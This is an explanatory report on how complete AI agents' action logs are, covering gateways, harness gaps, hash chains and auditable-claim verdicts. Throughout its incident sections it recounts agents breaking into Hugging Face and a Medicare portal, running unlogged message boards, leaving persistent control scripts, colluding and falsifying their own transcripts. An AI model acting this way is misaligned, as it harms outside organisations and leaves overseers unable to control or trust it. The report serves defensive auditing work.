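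The software behind `host.mcp` receives every call, so it could presumably log each one with its arguments and result. That would give the reviewer 40 entries for the 40 posts. But Anthropic describes OpenTelemetry logging as an alternative for Cowork and Claude Code and does not list Claude Science. For now, a company that uses connectors in Claude Science should make sure it can get logs from the connectors or the services they call.

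### MCP gateways

An MCP gateway is a server that relays calls between clients and connectors. The company configures each client with the gateway's address, and the gateway forwards each call to the right connector and can log all the calls in one place. Microsoft, for example, offers a single MCP endpoint for many tools in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's Tina Schuchman said in the July announcement that the endpoint centralises identity and observability (the collection of records about what software is doing).

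The July version made gateways easier to build. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires clients to copy the request type and tool name into the headers of each web request. A gateway can therefore log the type, such as `tools/call`, and the name, such as `post_message`, without reading the rest of the request. An MCP gateway can read these headers because the client's encrypted connection ends there, but a web proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't.

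A log built only from these headers would show that the agent posted a message, but not the channel or the text. A connector's developer can have other inputs, such as the channel, copied into headers too, but the specification advises against this for sensitive information. The headers could also be wrong. Connectors must reject a request whose headers don't match its contents, but if a faulty connector skipped this check, a client could label a post as a search. A gateway used for auditing should therefore read the full request, as it must anyway for clients on older versions of MCP, which don't send these headers.

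The gateway has no record of what a connector does after receiving a call. It also misses actions that reach the chat service another way:

| Route to the chat service | What the gateway can log |
|---|---|
| A connector reached through the gateway | The call and the reply |
| A local connector that the harness starts itself | Nothing |
| A remote connector that an employee added by its own address | Nothing |
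| A script that contacts the chat service directly with a token | Nothing |
| The chat service's website, opened in a browser | Nothing |

A proposed extension to MCP would also let some file contents bypass the gateway. The Model Context Protocol's blog described the experimental design in November 2026. For a large file, the client would send the connector only details such as the type and size, then upload the file directly to storage. A gateway would log that the agent had uploaded a 100-megabyte PDF but would have no copy of it. The client can include a digest of the file, which is optional unless a tool requires it. If the gateway logged the digest, an auditor who later obtained the PDF could check whether it was the file the client had described.

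A script that calls the service directly is a particular problem when the client holds the service's token. Obot's *MCP Token Security* gives the example of a client that can use its token for HubSpot, a customer database, either through MCP or directly, outside the company's MCP logs. The warning is sound, though Obot sells MCP software and benefits from it. A company can reduce the risk by keeping such tokens in the gateway or the connector, where scripts on the laptop can't read them. If the chat service allows it, the company can also restrict access to the service's programming interface to the connector's network address. An agent could still post from the browser with the employee's login, and the company would need the chat service's own log to find those messages.

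## How agent actions come to be missing from logs

A log would still have gaps even if every route around the gateway were blocked. For example, a harness may discard a reply, or a script may keep working after the session ends. In the incidents that came to light at OpenAI in 2026, by contrast, the company's systems had recorded much of what its agents did, but staff didn't read the records in time or didn't recognise what they meant.

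### Replies that the harness discards

SWE-agent rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, or a tool call with an argument it doesn't accept, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5 twice on each of 14 tasks. In 19 of the 28 runs, the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

In the study, researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses (9%) would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A company that has only the saved records can't tell which ones are misleading.

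SWE-agent loses only the replies it refuses, so the number missing from the log depends on the model as well as the harness. A company that switched to a model that often sends several tool calls at once could make its log less complete without changing its logging settings. The simplest fix is for the harness to save each reply before checking whether it can use it.

Sometimes the harness keeps an event but doesn't display it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar assistants, which people run on their own machines and can extend with third-party add-ons. In these systems, the messaging channel and a verbosity setting help determine how much of the transcript the user sees. An employee who finds no tool calls in the chat should therefore check the stored transcript before concluding that the calls are lost.

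### One call, many effects

One tool call can have many effects that the transcript doesn't list, as with the program that posted to 40 channels. These effects can also occur on other organisations' computers, where the company has no monitoring.

OpenAI describes such a case in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent got a public screenshot service to open a page that contained code. The service's browser ran the code, which requested data from other services, and the screenshot service returned the responses to the agent as an image.

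The agent's transcript could contain its request to the screenshot service and the picture it got back. The service's browser made the requests in between, so only the screenshot service and the services it contacted could have logged them directly. The contacted services' logs would also have shown the screenshot service's network address instead of OpenAI's.

### Programs that outlive the session

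A session transcript stops when the session does, but a program the agent started may keep running. In the renewal example, the agent might start a script that checks the supplier's website every hour for the countersigned contract and saves it to the shared drive. The transcript would contain the command that started the script, but no record of the file the script saved a week later. The file server would record the employee as the author of that file, even if she was on holiday at the time.

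In the Hugging Face incident, an agent installed a control script on some of the company's servers. Every five seconds, the script fetched a file of commands from a public dataset, ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The script could keep doing this after the session that installed it ended. OpenAI found that a separate agent run had read four of the uploaded result files without ever contacting the servers. An investigator who read only the second run's transcript would see the results without a record of how they were produced.

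A run's transcripts can also be incomplete when its agents use material that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents in another run found key material that earlier agents had left on one of OpenAI's internal servers, and used it to regain administrator access. It was impossible to tell from the later agents' transcripts alone how the key material got there.

Agents can also start without a person's request. Pirch and colleagues list scheduled jobs and automatic messages from other programs among the events that trigger an OpenClaw-style agent. If a scheduled job starts the harness, the new session should have its own transcript, and an investigator has to connect it to the session that created the schedule. If the job starts an ordinary script, its work may have no transcript. A company can reduce this gap by comparing the lists of running programs and scheduled jobs from before and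 after each session.

### Messages left in shared places

Agents can exchange information through any place where one can write and another can read. If nobody treats that place as a communication channel, it becomes an unlogged side channel, which is a way for an agent to act or communicate without being recorded in the log in question. Another log may still contain traces of the exchange.

OpenAI's agents left each other messages on Artifactory, a server from which they installed software packages because they weren't supposed to have direct internet access. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed for a training task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and the server became a message board. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, agents started a new board by writing their messages into directory names.

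The agents wrote these messages in the names of directories they created on a package server. They didn't use OpenAI's official tool for agents to work together, so a log of that tool would have contained none of the messages. The server could record each new directory, and the agents' transcripts contained the commands that created them, but a reviewer would have had to read the directory names to tell a conversation from routine software installation. Many of the agents also shared one login until early July, so a reviewer couldn't have identified the sender from the account name in the server's log.

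When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised channels of this kind without agreeing on them in advance. Agents first wrote notes to a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents that came across the notes sometimes inferred that they weren't the only ones using the system and could collaborate there.

AI agents could pass information to each other through an office's shared drive. One employee's agent might save a note that a supplier will accept 4% less, and a colleague's agent might read it before a negotiation. The logs would contain a file write in one session and a file read in another. To discover the exchange, an investigator would have to search across sessions for files that one agent wrote and another read.

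Agents can also use a public website as the shared place. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier that year, and that the events closely resembled those before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

### Recorders that fall behind

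A recorder that receives events faster than it can store them has to slow down the programs it monitors or discard some events. The Linux audit system, for example, holds events in a queue of limited length until a separate program writes them to disk. If the queue stays full, Linux discards new events and counts how many it has lost. An administrator can set the computer to halt instead, but few companies would accept that on an employee's laptop.

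An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. An agent's search program opens 20,000 files a second for four seconds. The recorder can write 5,000 events a second, and its queue holds 8,000. The queue fills in about half a second, and by the end the recorder has kept this many of the 80,000 events:

events kept = (5,000 × 4) + 8,000 = 28,000

The recorder has lost the other 52,000 events, or 65%. An employee opening files by hand would never fill the queue, so a recorder that has worked well for years could fail when the company starts using agents. The losses also occur in the busiest seconds, such as when an agent copies a whole folder, and these are often the ones an investigator most needs. The company can tell from the count of lost events that its log is incomplete, but not which files are missing from it.

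Agents can create heavy loads. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July message board. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, but they split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so their traffic took up about 1.2 million entries on the server. An earlier burst of agent activity had made the package server unavailable on 4 July.

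A company can test its own recorder by running a script that opens a known number of files as fast as possible and then counting the entries in the log.

### What came to light in 2026, and how

The table covers five sets of actions by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

| Action | What revealed it | Time to discovery | State of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board, 12 May | An internal team observed an agent using it | About two weeks | Recorded and noticed, but not understood by those in charge of incidents |
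| An agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's review of earlier agent activity | 54 days | Recorded but unread at OpenAI; unclear at the portal |
| Agents gain administrator access to the package server, 26 June | A security alert after the server failed | Nine days | Recorded; responders to an earlier alert let the run continue |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring, then an alert at OpenAI | At most five days at Hugging Face, nine at OpenAI | Recorded by both companies, but unread at OpenAI |
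| Agents attack OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | A security alert | The same day | Recorded and read |

Each of these actions left some record, but an action that left none could hardly have appeared in the companies' reports, so these cases cannot show how common unrecorded actions are. The cases are better evidence of how long a company can hold a record without acting on it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

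OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching parts of the internet it wasn't allowed to use. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. They also identified the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

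The package server failed a week later. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance, although the responders to the June alert had described it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

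Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A more complete log would have made little difference on 27 June, because the responders already had the essential facts.

OpenAI has since introduced automated monitors that read the agents' written reasoning and tool actions during research runs and can page security staff at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the evidence was available in time, but nobody was reading it. However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alarm would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June.

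### How two companies found the same intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its automated monitoring flagged an intrusion earlier that week. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used or whose it was.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's responders to unusual activity in its own research systems. They had no reason at first to connect it with Hugging Face.

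The link between the two companies' evidence emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and reported them. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had already led it to replace two of the credentials, and that it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face had evidence of the effects but did not know who had caused them, while OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but had not recognised those effects. The credentials, server name and storage account served as correlation identifiers that connected the two sets of evidence, although nobody had designed them for that purpose.

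Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, a technical timeline released on 28 July (Willison, 2026), also drew on logs from outside its own systems. According to the company's account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from logs on a code sandbox that the agent had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. The true total may be higher, because the figure includes only the actions they could recover.

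### How much the transcripts covered

METR's investigation produced a rare estimate of how complete a large collection of agent transcripts was. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied about 285 transcripts. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched instead for the message board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The first set omitted most of the agents involved.

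To test whether the larger collection was complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that estimate could be off by several percentage points either way.

Most of the missing activity came from agents whose transcripts METR had. These agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but most of their transcripts left out some of their actions. METR attributes this partly to resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked, and found that some transcripts also ended early. The test can't show how often other kinds of action were missing, because it sampled only actions that posted something to the board.

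The board was incomplete too. OpenAI estimates that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the package server. Agents also shared files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face, but METR believes these contained only a small minority of the relevant communication.

The transcripts METR used also gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates are good enough to follow an attack over several days, but an investigator might struggle to use them to match a single command to an entry in another company's log.

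Agents in the incident also tried to falsify their own transcripts. METR estimates that they succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. However, OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

METR's investigators couldn't read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. An organisation that uses AI to review its logs should check that the AI processed every file, just as it would check that the logging program recorded every event.

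OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). Agents seem more likely to look for another route when they can't finish their task by the permitted one. Companies could therefore have human reviewers start with sessions that contain repeated failures or blocked requests, provided that the harness saves those failures.

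### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI test, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

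On 11 August, OpenAI discovered that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it was reviewing earlier training and test activity after the Hugging Face incident. So OpenAI still had a record of the June access, but examined it only after a different breach prompted a review.

OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the Australian government, by email to a public mailbox on 10 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email the next day. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

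Log entries that record an agent's actions can expire during delays like this. If the portal kept its server logs for 60 days, for example, the entries for 18 June would have expired on 17 August. The agency could have saved them if OpenAI had called on the day it found the access, but they would have been gone by the time the email arrived.

It isn't publicly known whether the portal logged the agent's activity. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the activity. The agent used a public reporting page and didn't need an account or password, so an access log might contain only requests from an anonymous visitor. The files it wrote to the server may be better evidence, if they are still there.

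OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent opened patient records, but how much this proves depends on what the review could cover. OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to make the portal's server run instructions, and a transcript may include an instruction but not everything the server did in response. The government has also said that the agent didn't reach individual medical data. That statement is stronger evidence if it is based on the portal's own logs than if it repeats what OpenAI reported.

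## Why a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete

Companies often respond to doubts about a log by making it tamper-evident, so that a check can detect later changes to its entries. This protects the log's integrity, but the check covers only what is in the log, so it can't reveal an email that the harness never logged. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) says that researchers have studied how to make logs immutable, and asks instead whether a log stays complete under real load.

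### Append-only files and hash chains

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or remove them. Linux has a file attribute for this. According to Pirch and colleagues, most OpenClaw-style agents instead keep an ordinary log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. In their tests, an attacker who could only send the agent chat messages tampered with the log files of three out of four agents. Even with an append-only file, an administrator can remove the attribute, edit the file and restore the attribute.

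A hash chain makes edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that have the same fingerprint. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

An auditor checks the chain by recalculating every fingerprint from the first entry onwards and comparing the results with the stored values.

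Suppose an agent sends four emails, but the third goes out through a script and the harness logs only the other three. To keep the arithmetic short, let the numbers 412, 275, 638 and 190 stand for the four emails. The invented hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. (It would be useless in practice, because anyone could find two inputs with the same result.) Starting from 0, the harness calculates:

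- h(1) = 7 × 0 + 412 = 412
- h(2) = 7 × 412 + 275 = 3,159, which leaves 159
- h(3) = 7 × 159 + 190 = 1,303, which leaves 303

The auditor repeats the calculation, gets 412, 159 and 303, and the chain verifies. The missing email, 638, was never part of the calculation, so its absence can't cause an error.

If someone later changed the first entry from 412 to 413, the auditor would compute 413 for the first fingerprint, but the log would still have 412. However, someone who can edit the entries can usually edit the fingerprints too, and replacing them with 413, 166 and 352 produces a chain that verifies. On its own, a chain proves only that the entries and fingerprints match.

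The end of a chain is also weak, because cutting off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a logging system for agents by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry. In their design, each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before, so no entry checks the last one.

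### Signatures and changing keys

A valid signature on a log entry shows that the holder of a private key signed it and that nobody without that key has changed it since. But if the harness holds the key, it can rebuild the chain and sign the new version.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. Their method prevents the attacker from reading earlier entries, or from changing or destroying them without detection. The conference version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the construction. Leaving out the encryption, it works like this:

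1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine calculates a code from the chain's latest fingerprint and the current key. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
3. The logging machine hashes the key to get the next one, then destroys the old key.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only key 501. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover the earlier keys or produce valid codes for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect this when it next communicates with the compromised one. According to Schneier and Kelsey, cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that can't be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached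 a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The protection covers only entries made before an attacker takes over the machine, because afterwards the machine logs whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey repeated this warning in a message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, saying that such logs work only if the machine records events faithfully at the time. An agent's harness may fail to do this from the first entry, even without an attacker. SWE-agent, for example, discards some of the model's replies by design. The method also requires the logging machine to destroy its old keys, because an operator who secretly kept the starting key could rewrite any entries that the trusted machine had not yet received.

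### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint is a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint kept by another party, such as an auditor or a customer. The table uses the same four emails and compares ways of treating the third. In the first three rows, the other party took its checkpoint after the harness logged all four.

| What happened to the third email | Fingerprints in the log the auditor gets | Does the chain verify? | Checkpoint | Does the last fingerprint match it? |
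|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged and kept | 412, 159, 751, 447 | Yes | 447 | Yes |
| Logged, then removed | 412, 159, 447 | No | 447 | Yes |
| Logged, then removed, and the chain rebuilt | 412, 159, 303 | Yes | 447 | No |
| Never logged | 412, 159, 303 | Yes | 303 | Yes |

The last two rows contain the same log. The checkpoint exposes the removal because the other party received 447 while the third email was still in the log. If the harness never logged the email, the log passes both checks, just as it does when nothing is missing.

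*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) goes further than Schneier and Kelsey and assumes that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start. In its design, the keeper signs and publishes a new fingerprint after every event. Auditors can then demand a membership proof, which shows that a particular event is still in the log, and an incremental proof, which shows that a later fingerprint extends an earlier one without changing the events already recorded.

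With a plain chain, such proofs have to include every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the fingerprints in a tree, which reduces the proof of one event's place in a log of 80 million to about 3 kilobytes, where a chain might need 800 megabytes. Smaller proofs matter because people tend to skip checks that take too many resources, and a keeper who knows that nobody will check a fingerprint can tamper with the events behind it.

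A dishonest keeper could also maintain two versions of a log and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Each version passes verification on its own, so to detect the split, the two recipients have to compare checkpoints or get them from the same public place. Bindschaedler and colleagues posted fingerprints to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Their system detected all ten split histories with this step and none without it. They estimate that posting once every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network.

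All these guarantees begin when an event enters the log. Crosby and Wallach trust programs to submit events correctly, and acknowledge that a malicious program could submit garbage. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an entry before its batch is sealed, the log alone doesn't reveal the omission.

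Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log could reach the top level and still record only one action in ten. There is still a good case for using these protections more, since only two of the agent-logging approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### Three possible verdicts

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, generalizes from the missing email to what an auditor can conclude. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when four things are settled before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the log contains, because it does not specify these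 four things.

A claim that every action in scope complied with a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

- CONTRADICTED means that the records establish a violation by an authenticated action in scope. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- SUPPORTED means that the evidence shows both that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied.
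- UNDECIDABLE covers everything else, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

The argument assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. That party may sign the log and may leave actions out, but it never records an action it didn't take. The argument also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder is assumed to have given it.

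A decision rule is sound if it never returns SUPPORTED for a false claim or CONTRADICTED for a true one. A rule that always returns UNDECIDABLE is sound but useless, so we need to know when a sound rule can return another answer.

### Two histories with the same records

The earlier comparison of two months, identical except for one unlogged violation, is a case of what Zhao and colleagues call the same-records lemma. Take any two possible histories that leave the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. The proof takes three steps:

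1. The rule uses only the records, so it returns the same verdict for both histories.
2. SUPPORTED would be wrong for the history in which the claim is false, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong for the one in which it is true.
3. A sound rule must therefore return UNDECIDABLE.

The corollary on coverage applies this to missing actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that a sound rule can never return SUPPORTED if any history could gain one more violation without changing the independent records. This condition always holds when the auditor has only the audited party's log, and also when an agent can send email by a route that avoids the gateway. SUPPORTED would be wrong if the claim is false. Even if the claim is true, a second history with one added, unlogged violation would make it false and leave the same records, so the lemma requires UNDECIDABLE.

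An audited party can add signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints to its log and still leave out a violation. All three are calculated from the entries it submits, so they are the same whether or not the omitted violation happened, and the earlier proof still applies. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, a harness's own chain verified even though the records were false. A draft standard's requirement that logs be tamper-evident is not enough by itself to make a claim of complete logging provable.

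*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders, separate from the agent, that number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. This improves on a harness's own counter because the agent doesn't control the numbering. But the guarantee of completeness applies only to the channels that the recorders cover, so the proposal depends on the assumption that no relevant action takes another route.

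*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence records as "complete by construction". The architecture produces a record for every decision it makes about an agent's action. But if a script sends an email directly with a stored password, the architecture makes no decision and so produces no record. The claim is accurate for decisions, but an auditor checking emails still needs proof that no email could be sent without a decision.

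### Why one exception is enough

Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. Suppose a policy requires a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, for every external email. Zhao and colleagues show that one email without a grant settles the matter if the grant log is complete:

1. The records show that the agent sent the email. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, so the agent sent it in every history that fits the records.
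2. If a grant had covered the email, the complete grant log would contain it, and the audited party could not have removed it.
3. The log contains no such grant. The email therefore broke the policy in every possible history, and CONTRADICTED is correct.

The one violation refutes the claim even if the gateway lists 400 emails for the month and the agent's log is missing half of them. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match all 400 emails to grants and show that no others were sent by another route. Zhao and colleagues present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not guarantee SUPPORTED.

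An audited team has an incentive to log little, because detailed logs could refute its claim, while sparse logs will mostly lead to a result of UNDECIDABLE. Buyers and regulators can correct for this by treating that result as a failure to substantiate the claim, but not as proof of a violation.

### The March email case

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to one claim in five situations, which they call States A to E. They invented the records for teaching and have not yet tested the method on a real agent.

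A firm's agent reads documents in one folder, summarises them and emails documents to people. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". The auditor replaces this with the narrower claim that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, each such email must be covered by a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

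The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and calculates each attachment's fingerprint itself.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves just one outside lawyer. That permission may be worth fixing, but the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent in March, so the claim is UNDECIDABLE.

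State B concerns an email of 4 March labelled tx-19. At 10:02:11, the authorisation server logged that the user alvarez had approved a grant for it. The agent's log includes that grant in an entry at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the fingerprint match in all three logs, so this email met P-7. The claim about the whole month still depends on the other deliveries.

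In State C, the agent sent tx-23 to a press address on 6 March, after someone using alvarez's account clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant for it. The verdict on the March claim is CONTRADICTED.

The confirmation doesn't rescue the claim because P-7 requires a grant, and the two are different kinds of evidence:

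| | Confirmation in the chat window | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who records it | The agent's own interface | The authorisation server |
| Can the audited party invent or alter it? | Yes, in practice | No, if the server is independent |
| What it establishes | That the interface logged a click under an account | That a signed-in person approved this recipient and attachment |
| What it leaves open | Who clicked, and what they were shown | What the person understood |

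An IETF draft on the identity of AI agents also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Accountants use a similar control when they have one person approve a payment and another make it, and record the approval independently.

The firm could fairly reply that its original statement was about a person's approval, not grants, and that alvarez may well have approved the email. But under another of the paper's corollaries, if a policy requires a person to approve each action and only the audited party recorded the approval, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything. The original statement would therefore be UNDECIDABLE for tx-23, while the narrower claim is CONTRADICTED. An auditor who reports only CONTRADICTED could leave readers thinking that no person was involved, so the report should quote the exact policy next to the verdict.

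State D is the email whose approval records may have vanished in the storage migration. The agent's entry, tx-31, lists no grant and has no correlation identifier, and the server's log for that hour is gone. The verdict is UNDECIDABLE. Zhao and colleagues advise the firm to log a correlation identifier with every email so that an auditor could match whatever records survive.

State E again has four emails, three of them logged. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. The gateway lists a fourth email from the agent's account, and the authorisation server has no grant for it. People can also use that account, so the agent broke P-7 if it sent the email, but the claim doesn't cover the email if a person sent it. The email therefore stays UNDECIDABLE until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway entry that shows which program connected.

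Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of this log, so the auditor can't tell whether someone removed the fourth entry and rebuilt the chain or whether the entry never existed. A checkpoint might settle that, but if the entry never existed, the checkpoint wouldn't help identify the sender.

State C alone contradicts the March claim, whatever happens with tx-31 and the fourth email. Without State C, those two emails would leave the claim undecidable, no matter how many others matched.

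### If the assumptions fail

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is doubtful for real agents. Harnesses can log actions that never took effect, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. The results that rule out SUPPORTED still hold without this assumption, because an audited party that can invent entries as well as omit them has more ways to produce misleading records.

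The verdict in State C is less certain. The gateway's record shows that tx-23 left the agent's account, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. The agent could have prepared the email, failed to send it and logged it as sent anyway, and an employee could then have sent it by hand from the same account. The gateway's record would be the same, but the claim would not cover the email. Without the assumption, tx-23 becomes UNDECIDABLE for the same reason as the fourth email. A separate mail account that only the agent can use would fix both cases.

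Errors by the independent writer can make either verdict wrong. If the gateway drops entries when it is busy, an unapproved email may be missing from both its log and the agent's, which could lead to a false SUPPORTED. If the authorisation server loses a grant without anyone noticing, a properly approved email looks like a violation, which could lead to a false CONTRADICTED. State D is safer only because the firm knows which hour it lost. An auditor should therefore test the independent logs under heavy load, as a company would test its own recorder.

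The writer may also be less independent than it looks. If the same administrators run the agent and the authorisation server, they could add a backdated grant after a complaint. An outside checkpoint of the grant log, taken before the complaint, would expose a grant inserted later among the earlier entries.

The assumption that a person gave each logged approval can fail when an agent uses an employee's browser. If alvarez is signed in to the authorisation server in that browser, the agent might be able to open the approval page and click the button itself. The server would accurately log an approval from alvarez's account, the gateway's record would match, and the auditor would find that the email met P-7 although no person had approved it. A firm that relies on grants should block the agent's access to the approval page or require a step that the agent can't perform, such as touching a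 physical security key.

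## Independent logging and reconciliation

An auditor needs an independent record to test whether an agent's log is complete, meaning one made by a party or component that neither the agent nor its harness controls. A company can collect this record between the harness and the model, in the operating system's kernel, at a gateway, or from the service that receives the action. A record collected at any one of these points will miss some actions that another would include, so the company has to know which kinds of actions can be missing from the independent record as well as from the agent's log.

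### Signed receipts and replay

Researchers studied how to check a computer that someone else runs long before companies used AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and a few other computers act as its witnesses. When computer A sends a message to computer B, the system works as follows:

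1. A logs the message and sends it with a signed fingerprint of its log.
2. B checks the signature, logs the message and replies with a signed fingerprint of its own log.
3. A passes B's fingerprint to B's witnesses, and B passes A's fingerprint to A's witnesses.
4. The witnesses request the log entries behind these fingerprints. They check the chain, then replay the entries on a reference copy of the software to see whether it would have sent the same messages.

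If B later deletes the message from its log, the log no longer matches the fingerprint that A received. A harness and a chat service could exchange the same kind of receipt for every post. If either one then dropped a post from its own log, the other would have proof.

The guarantee requires that the computer under review or at least one of its witnesses works correctly. If two computers both omit a message between them from their logs, nobody will find out if the message affects no one else. Receipts between a harness and a connector would therefore prove little if the same company ran both. Receipts also don't show that a message is true, since a faulty weather station can log and sign a wrong wind speed.

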